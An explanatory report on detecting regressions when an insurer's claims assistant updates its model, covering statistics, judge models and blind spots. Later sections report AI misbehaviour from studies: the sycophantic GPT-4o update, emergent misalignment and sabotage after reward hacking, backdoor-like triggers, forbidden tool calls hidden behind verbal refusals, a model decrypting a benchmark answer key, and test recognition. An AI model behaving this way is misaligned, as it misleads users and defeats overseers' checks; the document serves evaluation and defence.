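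If something goes wrong, the quickest remedy is usually a rollback, which means returning to the previous version. To make this possible, the insurer has to keep the old model name, prompt, settings, search index and software as a set. Restoring only the prompt would create a combination that nobody has tested. Staff also need to find the customers who received wrong answers before the rollback, because it doesn't correct what the assistant has already told them.

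A company can't roll back to a model its provider has withdrawn, or use an alias to return to an earlier version once the alias points to a newer one. For example, a company that waits until 9 December 2026 to replace OpenAI's first GPT-5 snapshot will have two days to switch back. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team. It would be safer to switch months before the deadline, to leave time to return to the old snapshot if necessary.

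When rollback is impossible, the insurer can try to repair the prompt, and it may also be able to repair the weights if it controls them. Chaitanya and Gundakaram found that small edits to a prompt worked better than rewriting it. When they let the model rewrite the whole prompt after each failure, the new version often fixed the failed tests but broke others. They made steadier progress by showing the model the failed conversations and telling it to change only the responsible sections, usually 20 to 50 lines at a time.

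The insurer should rerun a failed case several times before it edits anything. If it adds an instruction after every chance failure, it will end up with a long prompt full of unnecessary rules, some of which may conflict. After a repair, it should run the whole suite and some new cases, since an edit meant to fix one failed conversation may fix only that one.

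## How can a real change be told from chance variation?

In the insurer's test of a new model version, 14 of the 400 cases got worse and eight got better, which looks like a decline. But if the two versions were equally good, each of these 22 cases would have been as likely to change for the better as for the worse. The insurer therefore needs to know how often 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8, in either direction:

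p = 2 × [C(22,14) + C(22,15) + … + C(22,22)] / 2²² ≈ 0.29

C(22,k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of 22. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 29% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the new version is worse. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. With 22 changed cases, the split would have to be at least 17 to 5.

This is an exact form of McNemar's test (1947). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for comparing language models, but tests only for declines, which would halve p to 0.14 here. The insurer can also test only for declines if it decides to before seeing the results.

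Whether outcomes change for better or worse matters more than how many change. Kübler and colleagues gave about 25,000 questions to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then repeated the test with the same weights, sometimes on different hardware or software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the outcomes changed, but accuracy did not decline significantly. They also tested compressed versions of the model, which are cheaper to run. Two of these changed nearly the same share of outcomes, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first lost no accuracy, while the second lost 0.8 percentage points, a highly significant decline.

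### The margin of error

The coin-toss calculation doesn't show that the new version is worse, but it doesn't show that the new version is as good, either. A margin of error makes this clearer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the approach that much of the later work builds on. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that the testers might have used. For the insurer, the larger set is everything its customers might ask. A different 400 cases would have given a somewhat different result, and the standard error measures how much such results typically vary. For a change in pass rate, it is

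SE = √[w + b − (w − b)²/n] / n

where w is the number of cases that got worse, b is the number that got better and n is the total. With 14, 8 and 400, the standard error is 1.17 percentage points. The measured change is −1.5 points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −3.8 to +0.8. If the insurer always calculated its ranges this way, about 95% of them would contain the true change. The new version could therefore be nearly four points worse than the old one, or slightly better.

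The formula works because both versions answered the same cases. If the insurer had only the two pass rates, it would have to allow for the possibility that one version got easier cases, and the standard error would be 1.46 points. Pairing often reduces the standard error by more than this. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when two models each get about half the questions right and disagree on a tenth of all the questions, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be.

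The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't if some are paraphrases of others. An assistant that misreads "Am I covered for a burst pipe?" will probably misread "Does my policy pay for burst pipes?" too. If questions come in groups of m wordings, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the square of the standard error grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

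Suppose the 400 cases were 100 questions in four wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5. The factor would be 2.5, so the 400 cases would be equivalent to 160 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to about 1.85 points. In one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The insurer can avoid the mistake by treating each group of paraphrases as one unit when it calculates the standard error.

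### Asking the same questions again

Results vary partly because testers could have chosen other questions, and partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces only the variation in answers. Miller recommended doing this, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured how much it helps. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that in paired comparisons the variation in answers was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so repeating each case is often worthwhile.

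If the insurer cares only about those 400 cases, repeating them can be enough to tell a real change from chance variation. But the insurer can't learn how the assistant handles questions unlike those cases, however many times it repeats them.

The insurer should rerun the whole suite on both versions, or at least all 22 cases whose results changed. Rerunning only the 14 that got worse, on the new version alone, would make that version appear to recover, because some of them will have failed through bad luck and will pass the next time. It would also leave unchecked the eight that improved, which may have passed through good luck.

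A company shouldn't reduce the variation by setting the temperature to zero, unless customers get that setting too. Miller warns that a lower temperature changes the behaviour under test and can make the overall result less certain. Software can do these calculations. *evalci* (2026), for example, describes a library that handles paired comparisons, grouped questions and repeated answers with decades-old statistical methods.

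### The smallest change a test would find

A test's power is the probability that it detects a true change of a given size. The minimum detectable change is the smallest one it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. To be significant, a measured change has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short about half the time. For the measured change to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

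minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The insurer's minimum detectable change is 2.8 × 1.17, or about 3.3 points. If the new version really were 1.5 points worse, this test would miss the drop about three times in four. Detecting a drop that small 80% of the time would take about 1,900 cases. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many cases.

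Rare failures need far larger tests. Suppose the assistant promises cover that the policy excludes in 0.4% of replies, and an update raises this to 0.9%. If the insurer collects n independent replies from each version, it can expect 0.004n failures from the old one and 0.009n from the new one. For rare events, the variance of a count (its standard error squared) is about equal to the expected count, so the difference between the two counts has a standard error of about √(0.013n). To be detectable, the expected difference of 0.005n must be 2.8 times as large:

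0.005n = 2.8 × √(0.013n)

n = 2.8² × 0.013 / 0.005² ≈ 4,000

With 4,000 replies from each version, the insurer would expect 16 failures from the old one and 36 from the new one. With 400, it would expect about two and four, which are too close to tell apart reliably. Kaplan uses the same two rates as an example because published rates of emergent misalignment are often below 1%. He adds that correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance in his data by up to three, which would raise the requirement to about 12,000 replies from each version. Writing harder cases, on which the assistant fails more often, is usually cheaper than collecting that many replies.

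A perfect score has a margin of error too. An assistant that mishandled 7% of all disputes would pass 40 dispute cases in a row about one time in 18. A single missed dispute should fail the new version even if the miss is not statistically significant.

To claim that an update made no important difference, the insurer needs an equivalence test. It decides beforehand how large a change it would tolerate, say three points in either direction, and checks whether a 90% range for the true change lies within those bounds. The range is 90% because the test checks each bound separately at the 5% level. The insurer's range, −3.4 to +0.4 points, extends past the lower bound, so the insurer can't claim equivalence, just as it can't claim a decline.

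With 1,600 cases and the same proportions of changes, the range would be −2.5 to −0.5. The decline would then be statistically significant but small enough to accept. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used this kind of test on a model compressed to about a quarter of its usual numerical precision. On 220 prompts, its answer quality stayed within 0.3 points of the original's on a seven-point scale. Kaplan fixed that bound before running the test, which matters because a company that chooses its bound afterwards can make almost any result look equivalent.

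### Testing every week

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the insurer runs 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

Testing many categories causes the same problem. With five independent categories, the chance of a false alarm in any one round is 23%. The insurer could divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which would require p to be below about 0.001 each week. But it would then miss many real changes, and it would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

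Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses a test that stays valid however often anyone looks at the results. It resembles a series of bets that something is wrong. Suppose the insurer will accept a failure rate of 4%, and each week its staff check 50 conversations chosen at random. They start with an imaginary £1 and stake it on each conversation in turn. If the assistant failed, the money doubles. If it succeeded, the money shrinks to 23/24 of its previous value. At a failure rate of exactly 4%, the bet is fair:

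0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 23/24 = 1

On average, the money grows only if the failure rate is above 4%. It stays the same at exactly 4% and shrinks at lower rates.

The insurer raises an alarm if the money ever reaches £20. In a fair game, the chance of this is at most one in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at £20 would finish with more than the starting £1 on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. This rule, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the test, not for each week.

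| Week | Failures in 50 conversations | Money at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | £0.52 |
| 2 | 3 | £0.56 |
| 3 | 5 | £2.65 |
| 4 | 4 | £5.98 |
| 5 | 5 | £28.18 |

At a 4% failure rate, about one week in 20 will have five or more failures in 50 conversations by chance. An ordinary weekly test would have raised an alarm in week 3, but it would also raise two or three false alarms a year. The betting test raises an alarm only after enough evidence has built up. If the failure rate doubled to 8%, a new test would typically need about 180 conversations, or just under four weeks, to detect the change.

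With a fixed bet, a long good period would leave the insurer with almost no money, and a later decline would take a long time to detect. Li avoids this by setting each stake according to earlier results, so that the stakes stay very small until there are signs of a problem. The test stays valid as long as nobody chooses a stake after seeing the result it applies to. The insurer must also be sure that 4% is a limit it will accept, not just an estimate from one good month. If the assistant's normal rate is 5%, the alarm may eventually go off even if nothing has changed.

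Li compared a betting test with an ordinary significance test repeated after every observation, using simulated streams of results in which nothing had changed. The repeated significance test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams, while the betting test did so in 3%, below its limit of 10%.

### Ten small losses

Suppose the insurer rejects any release that scores more than three percentage points below the one before it, and ten releases in a row each lose one point. The insurer accepts all ten, even though the assistant has gone from passing 385 of the 400 cases to passing 345.

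A significance test on each release wouldn't help much, because with a standard error of 1.17 points it would detect a one-point loss only about 14% of the time. The drift measure in *RADE* also compares consecutive versions, so it could stay low throughout.

If the insurer also compared each release with the launch version, it would reject the fourth, which would be four points worse. It still needs the comparison with the previous release. If the assistant gained five points over a year and then lost four in one update, it would still be a point better than at launch, so comparing it only with the launch version would not show the recent drop.

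### Measuring drift of a known size

A test may find no change because there is none or because it is too weak to detect one. Kaplan created drift of known strength in two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to see what his test could detect. Only Qwen has a separate phase in which it can reason step by step before answering.

He trained LoRA adapters for both models on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all while keeping the amount of training constant. He compared each version mainly with the one trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effects of fine-tuning itself.

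The test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to check whether the model would decline resources, access or influence its task didn't need. Kaplan calls this dimension self-interest and counts declining as the aligned answer. Another 30 questions checked whether the model would accept being stopped or modified. The test also included 35 plainly harmful requests. A third language model sorted the replies into categories.

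Every version answered every question twice, which Kaplan calls a null test. The true difference between two sets of answers from the same model is zero, even if the judge is biased, because any bias affects both sets equally. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about three points. The 95% range excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. The insurer can do the same test by running its old version twice. If 18 of the 400 cases change between those runs, 22 changes in the new version are unremarkable.

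Kaplan also measured where the variation came from. When the judge model rescored 600 replies, it gave 98.5% of them the same label as before. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' own answers. Adding questions would therefore improve this test more than making the judge more consistent.

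With 30 questions on self-interest, the test could detect a change as small as about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering. Qwen then gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its results varied little. The smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

An earlier trial also supports giving each category its own pass mark. A version of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower across seven kinds of behaviour combined, which was within the noise, even though its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

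### How reasoning can hide a change

The main results for Qwen are below. Changes are in percentage points, relative to the version trained on correct advice only. The last two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training data | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
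|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged, and the equivalence bound of 2.9 points was tight enough to rule out a large change. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. Llama's score fell by 19 points when it was trained on the same share of harmful advice.

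A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a further experiment on the 75% version, Kaplan limited the reasoning to 256 tokens, which usually cut it off before the model finished. The drop in aligned answers shrank from 21 points to 5. When he replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, the drop shrank only from 23 points to 15, and he treats that result as uncertain.

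Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so training may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. If so, almost any text in the reasoning phase, even dots, might move it back towards its old behaviour. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training correct the answer it would otherwise have given, which would explain why real reasoning worked better than filler. Finally, reasoning pushes every version's score close to 100%, which leaves less room for differences between versions, but this can't explain most of a 30-point gap.

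Misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model doesn't seem to have produced harmful plans in its reasoning and then concealed them in its answers.

Kaplan concludes that the drift "had been there all along", citing measurements of the model's internal activity, which also moved steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. But he took those measurements with reasoning off, so they are weak evidence of the model's state when it reasons. If training changed only the direct answers, the reasoning mode had no hidden drift. Either way, a test with reasoning on doesn't show how the model behaves with it off.

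The study used two small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately with harmful data, so the results don't show how often ordinary updates cause it. Two judge models rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, which slightly eases this concern. Most versions came from a single training run. Results also differed by up to about three points between servers, which is as large as the smallest change the test could detect.

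One of Kaplan's side results may matter more to the insurer, because its letters are mostly sound. With reasoning off, the Qwen version trained only on correct medical advice refused 31 points fewer harmful requests than the original model. With reasoning on, the drop was 9 points, small enough to be chance. He hadn't planned this comparison and it rests on 35 requests, but it suggests that reasoning can also hide the ordinary loss of refusals. The insurer should test the setting its customers get, and test again with reasoning off if anyone might later change that setting.

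### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge model can wrongly reject good replies and wrongly accept bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity q₁, the share of good replies it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of bad replies it rejects. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will on average report

reported rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

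Suppose the insurer's judge accepts 98% of good replies to requests for legal advice and rejects 80% of bad ones. If the true pass rate falls from 95% to 85%, the reported rate falls from 94.1% to 86.3%. The judge makes a ten-point drop look like one of about eight. The insurer can correct for this by having people label a sample of replies to estimate q₁ and q₀, then solving for θ:

θ = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

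A judge that makes the same mistakes with both versions makes a real change look smaller but doesn't create a false one. Kaplan relies on this when he argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison. But the judge may make different mistakes with the new version. Suppose the new version has learned to decline politely and then add "but you'd probably win", and the judge rejects only half of the new version's bad replies. If the true pass rate falls from 95% to 94%, the reported rate rises from 94.1% to 95.1%.

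The null test can't reveal this problem because it compares a model only with itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even modest bias can make the worse one look better. It advises against using one set of corrections for both models unless there is a good reason to think the judge treats them alike. The insurer's staff should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each version.

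The choice of judge can matter much more than a single judge's inconsistency. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 replies from a safety test. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular replies added another 16.7%. The usual standard errors leave this out, and in Messing's safety and political examples they were 53% to 70% too small. Adding questions doesn't fix it. If the judges' average scores have a variance of σ_J², and the insurer uses M judges and N questions, the variance of the result is roughly

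σ_Q²/N + σ_J²/M

where σ_Q² is the variance between questions. A larger N shrinks only the first term. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut Messing's standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

This is compatible with Kaplan's figure of 2% to 16%, because Kaplan measured how much one judge disagrees with itself and Messing measured disagreement between judges. If the insurer only wants to know whether the assistant has changed, it can keep the same judge, and much of that judge's strictness or leniency will cancel out. If it wants to claim that the assistant properly declines 98% of requests for legal advice, the choice of judge could determine whether the claim is true.

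### When the judge changes

An update can make a judge better or worse at its job, as well as harsher or more lenient. Of the five judge updates in *LLM Judges as Raters*, two clearly improved agreement with human essay marks and two clearly reduced it.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what goes wrong when a newer judge model replaces an older one. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score research proposals.

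| Judge update | What changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation, and the ranking changed less than with the other two | Adjust for the shift |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Scores fell for weak proposals and rose for strong ones | Score the old replies again with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new judge for this task |

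An average score would have hidden the worst of these problems. The new Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments wouldn't have noticed anything wrong. It also worked normally on a code-review task, so the insurer has to test a new judge on the insurer's own replies.

Zhang and Yang suggest a trial of about 200 judge calls on stored examples of known quality. The testers check whether the new judge still separates good examples from bad, then whether it ranks them as the old one did, and finally whether all the scores have shifted together. Zhang and Yang settled on their thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. Still, the trial gave a reasonable diagnosis of a later update, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. It found the new judge stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, although the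 shift on a larger set of proposals was 0.73.

A rented judge may change without notice, so the insurer also needs a way to catch changes it didn't plan. Li does this with anchors, a fixed set of old replies that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Because the replies never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. If the assistant's scores fall while the anchors' scores hold steady, the cause is probably the assistant or the questions customers ask.

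Li tested this in simulations built from two public datasets, using a real change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new judge was more lenient by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor rescored for every five new replies, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new replies, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

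The insurer could have the judge rescore 200 stored replies every week, which would cost little. Whenever the insurer changes its rules, staff have to score those replies again before anyone uses them to check the judge.

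## What can a model that passes its tests still get wrong?

Even with plenty of cases and a reliable judge, a company learns from its tests only about the behaviour they cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in testing, but OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI published a short account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a more detailed one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward probably encouraged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI believes the changes together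 weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI checked the update in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
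| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The expert testers hadn't been told to look for it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few testers' unease and released the model.

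The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

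OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates. By August it had results from the new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the sycophancy score on stored messages fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The similar drops suggest that the test on stored messages now measures something users actually encounter.

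OpenAI took longer to add a test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its researchers were already studying the problem in May, but the company didn't test for it before releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for it in October. The model update that accompanied the addendum may explain the improvement that Kirgis and colleagues found that month in the model behind an OpenAI alias.

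### Behaviour nobody wrote a test for

The insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose an update makes its assistant more agreeable, and a customer writes that the assessor who inspected her damage is a crook. The assistant agrees, quotes the right excess in the right format and transfers the dispute to a handler. The reply passes the whole suite because no rule covers insulting the insurer's own assessor.

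No list of rules will cover everything, so a few experienced handlers could spend an afternoon talking to each new version, with the authority to delay its release. The insurer could also rerun past conversations with the new version and ask readers what has changed, without giving them a list of faults to look for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's use of this approach and warns that ordinary test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses that could provoke misbehaviour.

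Some faults appear only when a question resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. When the researchers changed the road trip in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

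GPT-4o was also fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the system prompt asked for answers in a code template, 22.3% were misaligned, though only 20% of the data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour didn't fully remove the effect.

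These faults were deliberate and extreme, but the results suggest that good letters may limit the effect of bad ones to certain contexts rather than remove it. A general safety test is unlikely to include cases that look like the insurer's training letters but are about other subjects, so the insurer should write some itself.

### Single questions and long conversations

Most test cases are a single complete message, but customers often explain what they want gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared the two by simulating conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance was 39% lower on average when the user supplied the details over several messages. The models' best attempts at a task got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. The models also tended not to recover from mistakes they made during a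 conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, they argue that the models still have the ability but misread what the user wants. They added a step that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, and this significantly reduced the loss. If they are right, the insurer still has to find such failures but may be able to fix them without retraining the model.

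An assistant that might answer correctly when a customer gives all the facts in one message may still get the answer wrong when they arrive over several. For example, a customer might ask whether a burst pipe is covered, mention three messages later that the house was empty, and then add that it had been empty since October. If the assistant said yes at the start, it may stick to that answer even though the policy excludes homes left empty for 60 days. The insurer should turn some of its test cases into conversations like this and run each several times, because a single run could easily turn out better than most.

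### Refusing in words and acting with tools

A model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently when it works as an agent. Kaplan describes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on its training rewards in coding tasks. The model also became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned in agent tasks.

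MacDiarmid and colleagues used Anthropic's own models and training systems. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the first part of the experiment with open-weight models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models also learned to cheat, but the misalignment that followed was inconsistent. One of the worst misbehaved 65% of the time in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a set of general questions, so someone who had tested it only on the general questions would have thought it nearly harmless.

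Cheating on coding rewards has little to do with an insurer's work, but a model with tools can also fail to hold to ordinary refusals. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote harmful requests for finance, healthcare, education and legal work, and gave them to five open-weight models with and without tools. The last two columns below show how often a model made an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused in chat. All figures are percentages.

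| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, neutral system prompt | Unsafe call, system prompt with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 63 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 25 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 25 | 23 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 8 | 4 |

Reminders in the system prompt helped some models a great deal but hardly helped Mistral. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests in the tool tests also named particular tools, so some of the difference between results with and without tools may come from the wording.

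A model can refuse a request in its final reply after making a forbidden tool call in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six leading models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They counted 219 such cases even when the system prompt included safety instructions. They judged the replies only after the tool calls had finished, so in some cases the model may have fetched private data and then declined to reveal it. That is better than revealing the data, but the model would still have accessed it without needing to.

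Training a model on written refusals may also change how it uses tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which training on 80 refusals and 80 ordinary replies reduced harmful tool calls in some models. In one of those models, it also reduced legitimate calls.

If a customer asks the claims assistant about a neighbour's claim, it might reply "I can't share that" after opening the neighbour's file. A judge that reads only the reply would pass the assistant. The insurer should check the system log for every test in which the assistant should refuse, and its software should block access to other customers' files even if the model tries to open them. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks in all six models but didn't reduce how often the models attempted those calls, so the insurer should count blocked attempts as failures too.

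### Test cases in the training data

The insurer could easily train on some of its test cases by accident, because it takes test cases from complaints and corrected replies, and it might use the same corrected replies to train its next adapter. Suppose 20 of its 60 test requests for legal advice end up in the training data, and the assistant then correctly declines all 20 but only 32 of the other 40. It scores 87% on the test, although it declines only 80% of the requests it wasn't trained on.

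The insurer can search its training data for test messages and close paraphrases, and keep a second set of cases that nobody uses for training or prompt editing. *Teaching Claude Why* showed that exact copies aren't the only risk. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed got better safety scores, even though the models never mentioned being tested.

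A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Heidari and colleagues describe two such cases among 1,266 problems on BrowseComp, a test of web research. After ordinary searches failed, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted the answer key. The insurer should keep its expected answers out of any document store the assistant can search.

### Models that recognise a test

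Many models can partly distinguish tests from ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues examined six open-weight models and found that each one's internal activity differed between test questions and real users' messages. When a random test question was paired with a random user message, a simple score based on activity at the layer where it worked best identified the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' replies rarely mentioned the difference. In at least 93.9% of each model's replies to questions from an honesty test, a judge found no sign that the model thought it was being tested.

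Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. Heidari and colleagues cite a study in which such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and another in which models acted covertly less often when they reasoned about being evaluated.

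*Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' values bias their answers. Most models showed little sign of recognising the test by themselves, but telling them that it was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. They may simply have taken this as an instruction to be careful, so the result doesn't show that a model's own suspicion would have the same effect. The evidence so far suggests that such suspicion affects some models on some tests and has a negligible effect in other cases. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

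The problem is probably smaller for the claims assistant, because most of its test cases come from real messages. The insurer can make the cases more realistic by replacing obvious placeholders such as "Test Customer". It can also compare the suite's pass rate with that of similar live conversations. A large gap could have other causes, such as harder questions, but it would be worth investigating.

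### Reviewing live use

The most direct way to find what the tests miss is to read what the assistant tells real customers. A random sample gives a fair picture of overall quality, but it is a slow way to find rare faults. If one conversation in 200 contains a serious error, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n conversations is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 50 conversations, this is 22%. Reaching 95% takes about 600, or 12 weeks of reading 50 a week.

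Reviewers can find faults faster by checking the conversations most likely to contain them. Suppose a simple program flags the 5% of conversations that look most suspicious, and these contain 60% of the errors. If the overall error rate is 0.5%, the rate among the flagged conversations is 0.6 × 0.5% / 5%, or 6%, so 50 of them would contain about three errors. OpenAI's LASER method similarly combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. The insurer would still need to review some random conversations to estimate the overall error rate and to find faults that the program doesn't flag.

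It can also follow figures that its business already produces.

| What to follow | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Wrong or offensive answers | Customers rarely complain about a wrong answer they like |
| Share of conversations transferred to a handler | Missed disputes or needless transfers | A storm or a price rise can change the share when the assistant hasn't changed |
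| Customers who ask again within a day | Unclear or incomplete answers | Some of them have a new question |
| Subjects of questions | Subjects missing from the suite | The program that sorts the questions makes mistakes |

To find missed disputes, reviewers have to read conversations that the assistant didn't transfer. To measure how much the subjects of questions have changed, the insurer can add up the absolute differences between each subject's old and new shares and halve the total. Suppose questions last quarter were 40% about pipes, 30% about theft, 25% about storms and 5% about floods, and this week the shares are 30%, 20%, 20% and 30%. The result is ½(10 + 10 + 5 + 25), or 25 percentage points. The insurer could learn from this figure, but not from the score on the frozen suite, that it needs new cases and that someone should read the replies about hotels and ruined carpets.

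The way people use a model can also change more slowly. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous. It also acknowledged that it hadn't made this use a priority.

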